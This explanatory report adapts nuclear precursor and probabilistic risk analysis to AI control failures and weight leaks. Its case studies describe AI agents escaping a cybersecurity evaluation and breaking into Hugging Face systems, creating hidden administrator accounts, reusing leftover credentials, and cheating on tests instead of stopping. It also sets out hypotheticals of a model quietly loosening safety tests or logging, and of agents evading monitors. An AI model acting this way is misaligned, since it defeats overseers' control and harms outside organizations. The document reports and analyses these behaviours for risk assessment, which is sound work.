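Risk models allow for shared causes of failure. Wheatley and colleagues describe a Swiss plant's model, which includes 350 groups of components that might fail together. The NRC's program also considers unrelated faults that overlap in time, while the agency's separate process for rating inspection findings usually assesses one deficiency at a time. But analysts can include only the dependencies they know about, and the debris problem at Davis-Besse had existed since the plant was built.

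Double counting is easier to correct. The NRC's models include a 1.48% chance that a generator is out of service for maintenance or testing. Suppose one generator is broken for 15 days, and the other is under maintenance for seven of them. The model already allows for about five hours of maintenance in 15 days, so an analyst who added the seven days would count those hours twice. The NRC instead has analysts model eight days with the second generator not under maintenance and seven days with it under maintenance, then add the two results.

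The total can also be too high when analysts add up many events to estimate how often core damage occurs. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the NRC gives Three Mile Island a CCDP of 1 because the core was damaged. The relief valve could have closed, so the same situation would not end in core damage every time.

Analysts may also be able to get the result they want by choosing which further failures to imagine. Lochbaum notes that if the NRC combined every event with a ruptured reactor vessel, even a burned-out light bulb in an office would be a precursor. The subtraction in ΔCDP prevents this particular abuse, because the burned-out bulb doesn't change the probability of a rupture and the difference is therefore zero.

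Less obvious choices can still change the result greatly. For the same year at Davis-Besse, the NRC calculated a chance of core damage of about 50 in a million from pressure forcing out a cracked nozzle, 600 in a million from the damaged lid, and 6,000 in a million from all three problems together. Each is a reasonable estimate of a different risk. Standard models, a second analyst and comments from the plant's operator make it harder for an analyst to choose a path to get a particular result, but readers still need to know which paths an estimate includes.

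Lochbaum's main complaint is that the results arrive too late. The final Davis-Besse analysis came out almost three years after the discovery. Lochbaum knows of no case where the program found a problem that others hadn't identified months or years earlier, and calls the program "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin". The delay is a strong reason not to wait for a precursor analysis before making repairs. The NRC does not wait for one. It has a separate program that produces a rough risk estimate within several days to help decide how closely to inspect the plant. The slower analysis is more useful for comparing events across plants and years, and for correcting the models used in the quick estimates.

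### What the method needs that AI lacks

The nuclear program began with a supply of reports that AI regulators lack. American law already required plants to report failures of safety functions, whether or not anyone was hurt. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". AI reporting laws are narrower, and AI companies have no resident inspectors who would notice a failure to file.

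Even in the nuclear industry, changes in reporting can distort the results of precursor analysis. Lochbaum found that plants filed 3,861 reports in 1981 and 370 in fiscal year 2013, mainly because the NRC had stopped requiring reports of minor events. The share of reported events that qualified as precursors rose sharply over the same period, but this did not mean that plants had become more dangerous.

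The method also needs failure rates. To estimate how often a generator fails to start, an analyst divides failures by attempts. The first precursor analyses used a decade of records from American plants, including test results. AI has no comparable record of how often sandboxes hold, monitors raise an alarm or staff respond to one. A rate measured this year may also be wrong next year, because developers keep changing the barriers and the models those barriers must contain.

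Finally, analysts need an agreed model of the system. The Swiss plant's model has more than 200 initiating events and over 10,000 pages of documentation. Analysts of AI events do not have to start with that much detail. Sattison describes how the NRC began with standard event trees for two types of reactor and four initiating events, which was enough to follow risk across the whole industry. But even those simple trees all ended in core damage. AI researchers have not agreed on a similar point that most catastrophes must pass through, or on a standard list of the paths that lead to it.

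The nuclear record is also little help with deliberate attacks, because the NRC's program does not evaluate security-related reports. Unlike an equipment fault, a thief or an AI agent that gets past one barrier may study the next one and keep trying until that barrier fails, so the barrier's ordinary failure rate could be much too low an estimate of how likely it is to fail under attack.

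## Estimating the risk from a control failure

When AI agents break out of a test, nobody has the failure records needed to score the event as the NRC scores a reactor fault. An assessor can still build a small event tree by naming a catastrophe, tracing the paths from the event to that catastrophe, listing the barriers left on each path, and estimating how likely each barrier is to fail. Most of the estimates will be judgments, so the assessor should show each one as well as the total.

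### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment for decades, but Ziosi and colleagues find that its use in frontier AI is still limited. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapt methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. They say that current AI assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. Their workbook, meant for developers, evaluators and regulators, combines estimates for all the risks assessed into a "risk report card". It uses absolute estimates so that users can compare evidence from different kinds of tests.

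*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes two tools besides the event tree. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backward to its causes. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked conditions in which a change to one alters the probabilities of others, so it can represent a single condition that weakens several barriers at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws on the same tools to study people who use AI for cyberattacks.

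Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a model from the Hugging Face incident. In their model, an event counts as an incident only if the agent cheats to raise its score, escapes containment, gains usable access, keeps that access long enough to act, and goes undetected until it has affected someone outside.

Each stage has its own equation. For the escape, the log-odds are

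−2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × weakness of isolation,

where both inputs run from 0 to 1. With weak controls, the average capability is 0.625 and the average weakness is about 0.714, so the log-odds are about 0.11. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), turns this into a probability of 53%. The table gives the result for every stage when each input is at its average.

| Stage | Weak controls | Layered controls |
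|---|---|---|
| Cheats to raise its score | 36% | 36% |
| Escapes containment | 53% | 35% |
| Gains usable access | 46% | 25% |
| Keeps the access long enough | 32% | 21% |
| Goes undetected | 75% | 33% |
| All five | 2.1% | 0.23% |

Ozer and colleagues drew the inputs at random instead of fixing them at their averages, and ran the model 100,000 times for each set of controls. Incidents occurred in 2.498% of runs with weak controls, 1.868% with strong network isolation alone, 1.093% with strong monitoring alone, and 0.301% with every control strengthened. The rate with weak controls is higher than the table's 2.1% mainly because a more capable agent does better at four of the five stages at once.

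The authors chose all the inputs and coefficients by judgment and warn that the percentages hold only inside the model. To test their main finding, they ran the model 300 times, each time changing every coefficient at random by up to 25% in either direction. Layered controls led to the fewest incidents in every run, cutting them by 74% to 98%.

That finding is believable, but a model that assumes every control helps could hardly have produced a different one. The ranking of monitoring above isolation is less well supported, because monitoring appears in two of the five equations, once with a large coefficient, and isolation appears in only one. A reader who thinks isolation matters more would choose different coefficients and could get the opposite ranking.

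### From the event to a catastrophe

The model by Ozer and colleagues ends when an agent affects another organization, which had already happened at Hugging Face. To estimate catastrophic risk, an assessor has to continue from there to a specific catastrophe. In the examples below, that catastrophe is an incident caused by AI agents that kills at least 1,000 people within two years of the breakout.

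It is easy to leave out a definition of severe harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers found no definition of severe harm, so they defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

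The reviewers also found paths to severe harm that DeepMind's argument did not cover. DeepMind assumed that a misaligned model would need both an awareness of its situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human. Barrett and colleagues pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had to be stealthy, because the update went out through a channel with privileged access and the ordinary checks failed.

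On another path to harm, one model makes the harm possible and a different model later causes it. Developers use AI to write and review code, including code for the systems that test and monitor AI. A misaligned model could loosen a scoring threshold in a safety test, or add an exception that stops a system from logging certain actions. Each change would be small enough to pass review and would do no immediate harm. Months or years later, a more capable model could pass the weakened test or take actions that are no longer logged.

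This can happen even if the earlier model has no bad intentions. Staff may give reliable AI systems more and more of the safety work until nobody understands the work well enough to notice a fault. Barrett and colleagues consider this highly plausible without strong oversight. They rate the plausibility of deliberate sabotage as low to moderate, but rising.

Something similar happened on a small scale on July 19, when agents running on a different OpenAI model used keys left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator control. The assessor should therefore look for paths that start from what the agents left behind, as well as paths in which the same agents continue.

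| Path from the July breakout | What would have to happen next | Barriers left |
|---|---|---|
| The agents keep going | They pursue a lasting aim, keep their access and use it in a deadly attack | Their own limits, cleanup, detection, the target's defenses |
| An accident | While trying to cheat, they disable a system that people's lives depend on | Separation of vital systems, backups, quick repair |
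| A later model | It finds keys or weakened defenses that the agents left behind | Cleanup, the later model's training, new monitoring |
| Human attackers | Criminals find credentials or data that the agents posted publicly | Replacement of credentials, the target's defenses |

If the agents had also copied model weights, the assessor would need further paths for the people who obtained them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure and limit the damage. The sandbox, a prevention control, had failed in July, so much of the risk depended on the recovery controls. A list of only technical safeguards would miss important barriers, such as a hospital's ability to work without its computers for a day.

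Each path needs its own estimate. For the path involving a later model, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a useful weakness survives the cleanup, a 0.05 chance that a later model has harmful aims, a 0.2 chance that it finds and uses the weakness, a 0.2 chance that nobody detects it in time, and a 0.05 chance that the result is catastrophic. These numbers are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Their product is 3 in 100,000. If the developer rebuilds its systems and cuts the first probability to 0.03, the product falls to 3 in a million.

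### Estimating whether a barrier will fail

A barrier's chance of failing depends on how often an agent tries to get past it and how often an attempt works. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, keeps these apart by writing the chance of an escape at each step as

e = a × b,

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds and *b* is the chance that the attempt takes effect. In one experiment that Bouke cites, agents tried forbidden actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the barrier failed in half the runs that tested it. In another, they tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, a failure rate of 13%.

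Persistence can defeat a barrier that looks strong against a single attempt. If *h* is the chance that any one step ends the run, whether by an escape, a success within the rules or the agent giving up, the chance of an escape within *K* steps is

(e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The formula assumes the chances stay the same from step to step. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping at each step and keeps going until it does. Its chance of escaping within 100 steps is 63%. If it also has a 4% chance of giving up at each step, its chance of escaping falls to about 20%.

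A model's willingness to stop is therefore a separate barrier, and the design of a test can strengthen or weaken it. Bouke cites an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 contradictory programming tasks. Letting the model flag a task for a human cut its rate of cheating from 54% to 9%.

Few published tests report the numbers these formulas require. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of AI agents, and only 11 fully recorded blocked attempts separately from successful ones. Without that record, an assessor cannot tell whether an agent behaved well or a barrier blocked its bad behavior.

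### A worked estimate for the Hugging Face incident

The tree below follows the path where the agents keep going. As in precursor analysis, it takes the failures so far as given, so it starts with the agents inside another company's systems. Hugging Face succeeded in locking them out, but the tree allows for the chance that it could have failed. The probabilities are invented to show the method.

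| Branch | Probability | Relevant evidence from July |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have lasting aims beyond the task | 0.02 | They were mostly trying to fool the test's scorer |
| They secure durable resources, such as accounts that survive a cleanup | 0.1 | Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created at OpenAI |
| Nobody detects them in time | 0.2 | Hugging Face caught them within days, but OpenAI had missed earlier warnings |
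| The outcome is catastrophic | 0.05 | There is no direct evidence |

If the branches are independent, the conditional probability of catastrophe is

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

The evidence for the first branch is mixed. Wijk and colleagues describe one coordinating agent that hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the program it had to attack. When other agents found no connection, the coordinating agent seemed to lose interest. An agent with a lasting aim would have had reason to keep the access anyway. But some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others, so their aims were already wider than their own scores.

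According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", though it kept using the stolen access. This is only weak evidence for a low figure for the last branch, because an agent with a lasting harmful aim might not have the same scruples.

The result applies to one event of this kind on one path. A yearly estimate also depends on the number of such events. With 50 a year, another invented figure, the chance of a catastrophe through this path would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. Other paths add to that risk. The later-model path had a probability of 3 in 100,000 per event, so an assessor who followed only the agents in the original event would have missed more than half of the combined risk from these two paths.

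### Why the barriers do not fail independently

Multiplying the four probabilities was justified only if lasting aims don't affect the later branches, which is unlikely. An agent with a lasting aim has a reason to collect accounts and hide them, and the resources it collects can then help it avoid detection. The secrets that agents read in July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

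The correct calculation uses, for each branch, the probability given everything that came before it. Suppose that lasting aims raise the chance of securing durable resources from 0.1 to 0.5, and that the chance of avoiding timely detection then rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The result is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000.

This is 20 times the first estimate. The next table shows the same calculation for 1,000 breakouts.

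| Out of 1,000 breakouts | Independent barriers | Dependent barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have lasting aims | 20 | 20 |
| They also secure durable resources | 2 | 10 |
| They also avoid timely detection | 0.4 | 8 |
| The outcome is also catastrophic | 0.02 | 0.4 |

A company could measure its barriers accurately and still make this mistake. Agents could secure durable resources in 100 of the 1,000 breakouts in both columns. With dependent barriers, 10 of those 100 cases would come from the 20 breakouts with lasting aims, and the other 90 from the remaining 980. The company would record the same 10% average either way. An average over many ordinary breakouts is therefore weak evidence about the rare ones that matter most.

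Even if agents with lasting aims always secured resources and always avoided detection, the product in this example would be 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. An assessor who knows the first and last probabilities can report that as an upper bound without knowing anything about the dependence.

Barriers that share a weakness can also fail together. At OpenAI, many research sandboxes used the same credential for Artifactory, and agents used it to gain administrator access. Ozer and colleagues admit that their model may understate this problem, since one wrong setting could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring at once. OpenAI now says that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls.

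Separate controls may still not be independent against a capable agent. Two locks from different makers are unlikely to jam on the same day, but a burglar who can pick one can probably pick the other. In the Ozer model, an agent's capability likewise raises the odds at four stages. To make barriers more independent, a developer should choose ones that an attacker must defeat in different ways. For example, skill at finding software flaws does not help an agent reconnect an unplugged cable.

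The probabilities can also change while the agents are running. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor interviewed in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), argues that OpenAI relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. A long task can create new risk as the agent gains capabilities, so each change should prompt a new assessment. For example, when an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, the chance of a serious intrusion rose even though nobody had changed the model or its instructions.

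Dependence between agents has a different effect and can either raise or lower the chance that at least one of them causes harm. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 0.1% chance of causing some harm. If they act independently, the chance that at least one causes it is about 50%. If they are copies of one model in the same situation and all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 0.1%. Bouke notes that if the assessor knows nothing about the dependence, the true value can be anywhere from 0.1% to 70%. These figures assume that each agent's own chance stays at 0.1%, but agents that share discoveries, as they did in July, can raise one another's chances.

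### Two readings of the 2026 escapes

People who accept the same facts about the escapes disagree about the danger. Some think the escapes happened because developers gave persistent models impossible or badly configured tests, switched off the safeguards, and left a way out. OpenAI leans toward this view when it calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier. Others think the escapes reflect a general loss of control, meaning that developers cannot reliably keep capable agents within limits wherever those agents run. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026), arguing that better safeguards will not be enough and that the training process has to change.

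In Bouke's terms, the main problem is the chance that an attempt takes effect if the event is read as a misconfigured test, and the chance that an agent makes an attempt if it is read as a loss of control. Both readings can be partly right because the two chances multiply, so halving either one halves the rate of escape.

There is good evidence that the test setups contributed to the incidents. Of the 22 incidents Bouke examined, 19 involved an open route out of an environment that was meant to be closed, and six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within the rules. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures that tasks no model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up on the agents' message board. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error blocked the command, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

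The 19 open routes are weaker evidence than they seem because most incident reports begin with an agent that got out, and so describe barriers that failed. If an agent tries a closed route and fails, there may be no report. The figure therefore shows that open routes are common among escapes, but it doesn't show that agents rarely look for them.

Other evidence supports the broader reading. In at least three of the 22 incidents, the agents could have completed their tasks within the rules. In 13, they carried on instead of stopping or asking for help. The incidents involved models from several developers, and in one, an agent deleted a company's database during ordinary use. The monitoring failures that OpenAI disclosed in October also involved agents it was using internally.

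But an agent can go out of bounds without having a lasting aim. Bouke notes that Google's Gemini stopped each of its three intrusions after identifying the system as real. Agents that continued were usually still working on their task. The 2026 record supports the claim that developers cannot yet rely on agents to stay within limits, but it provides much less evidence that agents have aims beyond their task.

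The next table gives each reading a set of invented probabilities, to show where the two disagree.

| Branch | Misconfigured tests | General loss of control | How many times higher | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting aims | 0.001 | 0.2 | 200 | Whether agents keep or hide access after their task is over |
| Durable resources | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | Attempts to create hidden accounts when the task doesn't need them |
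| No timely detection | 0.04 | 0.8 | 20 | Trials in which agents try to evade the monitors used in ordinary work |
| Catastrophic outcome | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | Exercises that test the defenses of vital services |
| Product | 2 in 10 million | 4 in 1,000 | 20,000 | |

The first branch is the most valuable to investigate. An assessor could give agents solvable tasks, clear rules and a working way to quit, then count every out-of-bounds attempt, including the blocked ones. If attempts almost disappeared, the misconfigured-test reading would become much more plausible. If they continued, the assessor could tell some agents that they had passed and see whether they gave up their access. An agent that kept credentials it no longer needed would be evidence of a lasting aim, though a few such cases could also be carelessness.

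Outsiders cannot run most of these tests without a developer's help. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to have the ability to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behavior, and ideally test what happens when parts of that data are removed. If removing a few faulty training tasks stopped the behavior, a developer could probably fix it. If the behavior survived many such changes, Mowshowitz's view would look stronger.

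OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on records of the July attack. In preliminary results, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. For the detection branch, this is some evidence that the probability of missing a similar attack is low. It is weaker evidence about agents that know about the reviewer and try to evade it, which is the situation relevant to the loss-of-control reading.

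### Are the numbers falsely precise?

A probability such as 2 in 100,000 can look like a measurement even when it is the product of four guesses. Barrett and colleagues chose not to give point estimates when they weighed the evidence in DeepMind's safety case, because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and many of their pieces of evidence overlapped. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

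The three decimal places in the Ozer model's estimate of 2.498% are misleading, because its 95% interval of 2.401% to 2.595% covers only the randomness of the simulation. To check whether the estimate was plausible, Ozer and colleagues compared it with the one similar rate they could find, from an experiment in which a model went through a whole series of cheating steps in 0.137% of trials. The estimate is about 18 times the experimental rate, and they say only that their results are not obviously incompatible with the experiment.

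People usually defend numerical estimates by saying that they help assessors find where they disagree, and the table of the two readings supports this. Two assessors who reported only "low risk" and "high risk" could argue for a long time without discovering that they agree about the last branch and differ most about the first. If they agreed on the first branch, the gap between their totals would shrink from 20,000-fold to 100-fold.

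Verbal estimates are also imprecise, and two readers can interpret one differently without knowing it. One might take "low to moderate" to mean 1% and the other 20%. If all four branches had that label, multiplying them would give the first reader an overall probability of 1 in 100 million and the second about 1 in 600.

However, this reply justifies only the estimates for the branches, not the use of the total to decide whether a system is safe. Suppose a developer accepts a conditional probability of catastrophe of up to 1 in 10,000. The July tree gives 2 in 100,000 if the barriers are independent, which is within the limit, and 4 in 10,000 if they are dependent, which is above it. Nobody has data that could settle which version is right, so a developer that wanted its system to pass could assume independence.

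An assessor should therefore report a range, the reason for each branch's estimate, and the assumption about dependence that changes the total most. In this example, the range would be 2 in 100,000 to at least 4 in 10,000, with a warning that it leaves out the other paths.

A developer can also act without an exact total. British safety regulation relies on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues explain that a named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. In the July tree, halving the chance of missing the agents would halve this path's risk whether the total was 2 in 100,000 or 4 in 10,000. The owner could approve better monitoring on that basis, though the absolute benefit would be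 20 times larger in the second case and would justify spending 20 times as much.

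## Estimating the risk from a weight leak

Staff can usually end a control failure, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights, and harm may follow months or years later. The risk therefore depends mostly on who has the model now and what they can do with it.

The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account bans work only while people use the model through the developer's servers. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes a model's weights, and the same is true of a theft. The stolen model keeps its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. The remaining barriers, such as the thief's lack of skill, the cost of computer chips and the defenses of possible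 targets, are mostly outside the developer's control.

### What to establish after a leak

| Question | Why the risk estimate depends on it |
|---|---|
| Which model and version leaked? | An internal version may be more capable than the public one, or may have no refusal training to remove |
| Who holds it? | A hobbyist, a criminal group and a government would use it differently, and some would pass it on |
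| Can they run it? | The weights are useless without suitable chips, software and staff |
| What does it add to the tools they already have? | A thief who could have downloaded an equally good model has gained little |
| How long will that advantage last? | Other models will eventually match it |

The third question offers little reassurance. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese models. These estimates use advertised prices, and a thief can't rent a stolen model from an ordinary hosting service. But a criminal group that can obtain its own chips could probably afford to run one.

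Answering the fourth question requires testing what people can do without the stolen model. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research organization Epoch AI, includes one such test. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A stolen model that could do only this would add little to what criminals can already do.

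### Marginal risk and its critics

The natural measure for a single leak is marginal risk, the risk the leak adds beyond what other available tools already allow. People can still disagree sharply about marginal risk, as they did over Anthropic's Mythos models in June 2026.

The US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company complied by disabling both models for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders objected, writing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, had told a hearing that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified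 systems within hours.

Both claims could be true, because Warner was describing what Mythos could do and the experts were comparing it with other models. Neither claim measures how much Mythos adds to what other models can already do. To find out, the agency would have to give other available models the same task and compare the results.

When the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was released, stealing one of the strongest closed American models, whose developers keep the weights private, would still have given a criminal capabilities that freely available models lacked. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore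 went too far in arguing that freely available models had made the dispute pointless.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that a series of small steps can hide a rise in total risk, which could happen with successive weight leaks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI see the same danger in successive open-weight releases and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

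A comparison can also go wrong if it looks only at capability. Suppose a thief steals the weights of a model that the public can already use through its developer's website. The thief gains no new capability but can now use the model without filters or monitoring. The right comparison is with tools that offer the same freedom, such as some open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given.

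### Worst-case fine-tuning

Ordinary test scores can understate what a thief will get from a model, because the thief can retrain it. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer retrains a copy of its own model for misuse, measures what the copy can do, and keeps the copy private. Wallace and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b.

They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a budget of at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behavior, and the test had three parts:

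1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities.
2. They trained it on biology problems while it used a web browser. The material included laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
3. They trained it on 264 hacking puzzles in which it had to break into a program or system and retrieve a hidden string. It had a browser and common hacking tools, and the researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

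They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both fields. They also compared the biology results with those of leading open-weight models.

| Test | Result after retraining |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test and worse on the rest; still below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
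| Biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly better than before, but within the margin of error and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, for any model tested |

The retraining helped much more with biology than with hacking. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and using the browser. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and the browser rarely helped with them. The model's failures on those tasks were mostly general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. A stolen model that is already a competent agent may therefore need little special training to be useful to a hacker.

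Repeated attempts could make up for some of the model's weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional puzzles with 367 tries at each. They note that a well-funded attacker could afford that many tries when searching public code for flaws, but that so many on a live system might attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

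The study has weaknesses that push its estimate of marginal risk in opposite directions. The researchers used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might make the model more capable than they did. But they did not retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way, which made gpt-oss-120b seem a bigger advance than it was. They also compared the models only by their scores, although one model may be easier to retrain or make fewer false statements than another.

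After a leak, a developer should run this kind of test on the exact version that leaked, and give the best open-weight model the same training and tools for comparison. It should repeat the test when better tools appear. It should also consider whether whoever holds the weights resembles the attacker assumed in the test, since a government or a rival AI company may have far more than a few million dollars to spend and may be able to build its own models.

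The reassuring result for gpt-oss-120b is weak evidence about the risk from a leak of a 2026 frontier model. Wallace and colleagues found that every model they evaluated was well below High in hacking. In April 2026, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

### How long the advantage lasts

A stolen model gives its holder an advantage until people can download one that is equally useful for the same purpose. The gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to how long that takes. Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its index.

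*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a smaller gap in overall ability. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model had replaced it.

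The size of the gap depends on the test. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short hacking tasks and by almost seven on long simulated attacks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can train for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be a better guide to what a model can do in unfamiliar situations.

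An assessor should use the gap for the relevant danger and adjust it for the date of the theft. For a hacking model, the gap is Epoch AI's six to seven months, not Raschka's three. If the gap is 6.5 months and a thief takes a model two months after its release, about 4.5 months of advantage remain. If the thief takes an unreleased model four months before anything comparable goes on sale, the advantage is about 10.5 months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so gaps based on public releases can understate the advantage from a theft inside a company.

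All these figures describe how quickly open-weight developers caught up in the past. UK AISI warns that its results do not predict whether these developers will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Developers may also choose to delay releasing their weights. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. Such a delay is sensible, but it extends the advantage of anyone who has already stolen a similar model.

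### A formula for the added risk

A simple formula combines the answers:

added risk ≈ chance that a capable misuser gets the weights × (yearly risk with them − yearly risk without them) × years of advantage.

The yearly risk is the chance that this misuser causes a catastrophe of the chosen kind. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a capable misuser gets the weights, the yearly risk is 0.4% with them and 0.1% without them, and the advantage lasts half a year. These numbers are invented. The result is

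0.3 × (0.4% − 0.1%) × 0.5 = 0.045%,

or about 1 in 2,200. The next table changes one term at a time.

| New evidence | Changed term | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.045% |
| Someone offers the file for sale on a criminal forum | Chance that a capable misuser gets it rises to 0.6 | 0.09% |
| A worst-case fine-tuning test uncovers a more dangerous skill | Yearly risk with the weights rises to 0.7% | 0.09% |
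| A strong open-weight model comes out | Yearly risk without the weights rises to 0.3% | 0.015% |
| Other models are catching up faster than expected | Advantage falls to three months | 0.023% |
| The thief took an unreleased model | Advantage rises to 10.5 months | 0.079% |

Subtracting the yearly risk without the leak from the yearly risk with it needs the most care. If those risks were 0.35% and 0.40%, an error of 0.05 percentage points in either one could double the difference or eliminate it. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk of a catastrophe that precisely. It may be easier to estimate the difference directly, by asking which steps of an attack the stolen model makes easier and how often attackers fail at those steps today.

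Errors in the terms also multiply. If the chance that a capable misuser gets the weights is 0.1, the difference is 0.1% and the advantage lasts three months, the added risk is 0.0025%. If those values are instead 0.6, 0.6% and 10.5 months, the added risk is 0.315%, which is 126 times as high.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes a single misuser. If someone posts the file publicly, the first term should be the expected number of capable misusers. With 20 of them, and the other terms as in the first calculation, the added risk is about 3%, 67 times the original result. That is probably too high, because the twentieth group is unlikely to be as capable or as determined as the first. But an assessor who kept using a probability, which cannot exceed 1, would get at most 0.15%. The number of holders can also grow for years after the theft, so a private leak can become a public one.

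The formula holds the thief's advantage constant until the day it disappears. If open-weight models instead catch up steadily over the half year, the average advantage is half as large and the added risk falls from 0.045% to about 0.023%. The formula can also underestimate the risk by leaving out a slow project that the thief finishes long after everyone else has an equally good model. The yearly risk should therefore count attacks by the date they begin.

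The formula can also give zero because the baseline has risen. Once anyone can download an equally useful model, the yearly risk from this misuser might be 0.4% with or without the stolen weights. The assessor should report that 0.4% as well as the zero. The leak may matter only briefly, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

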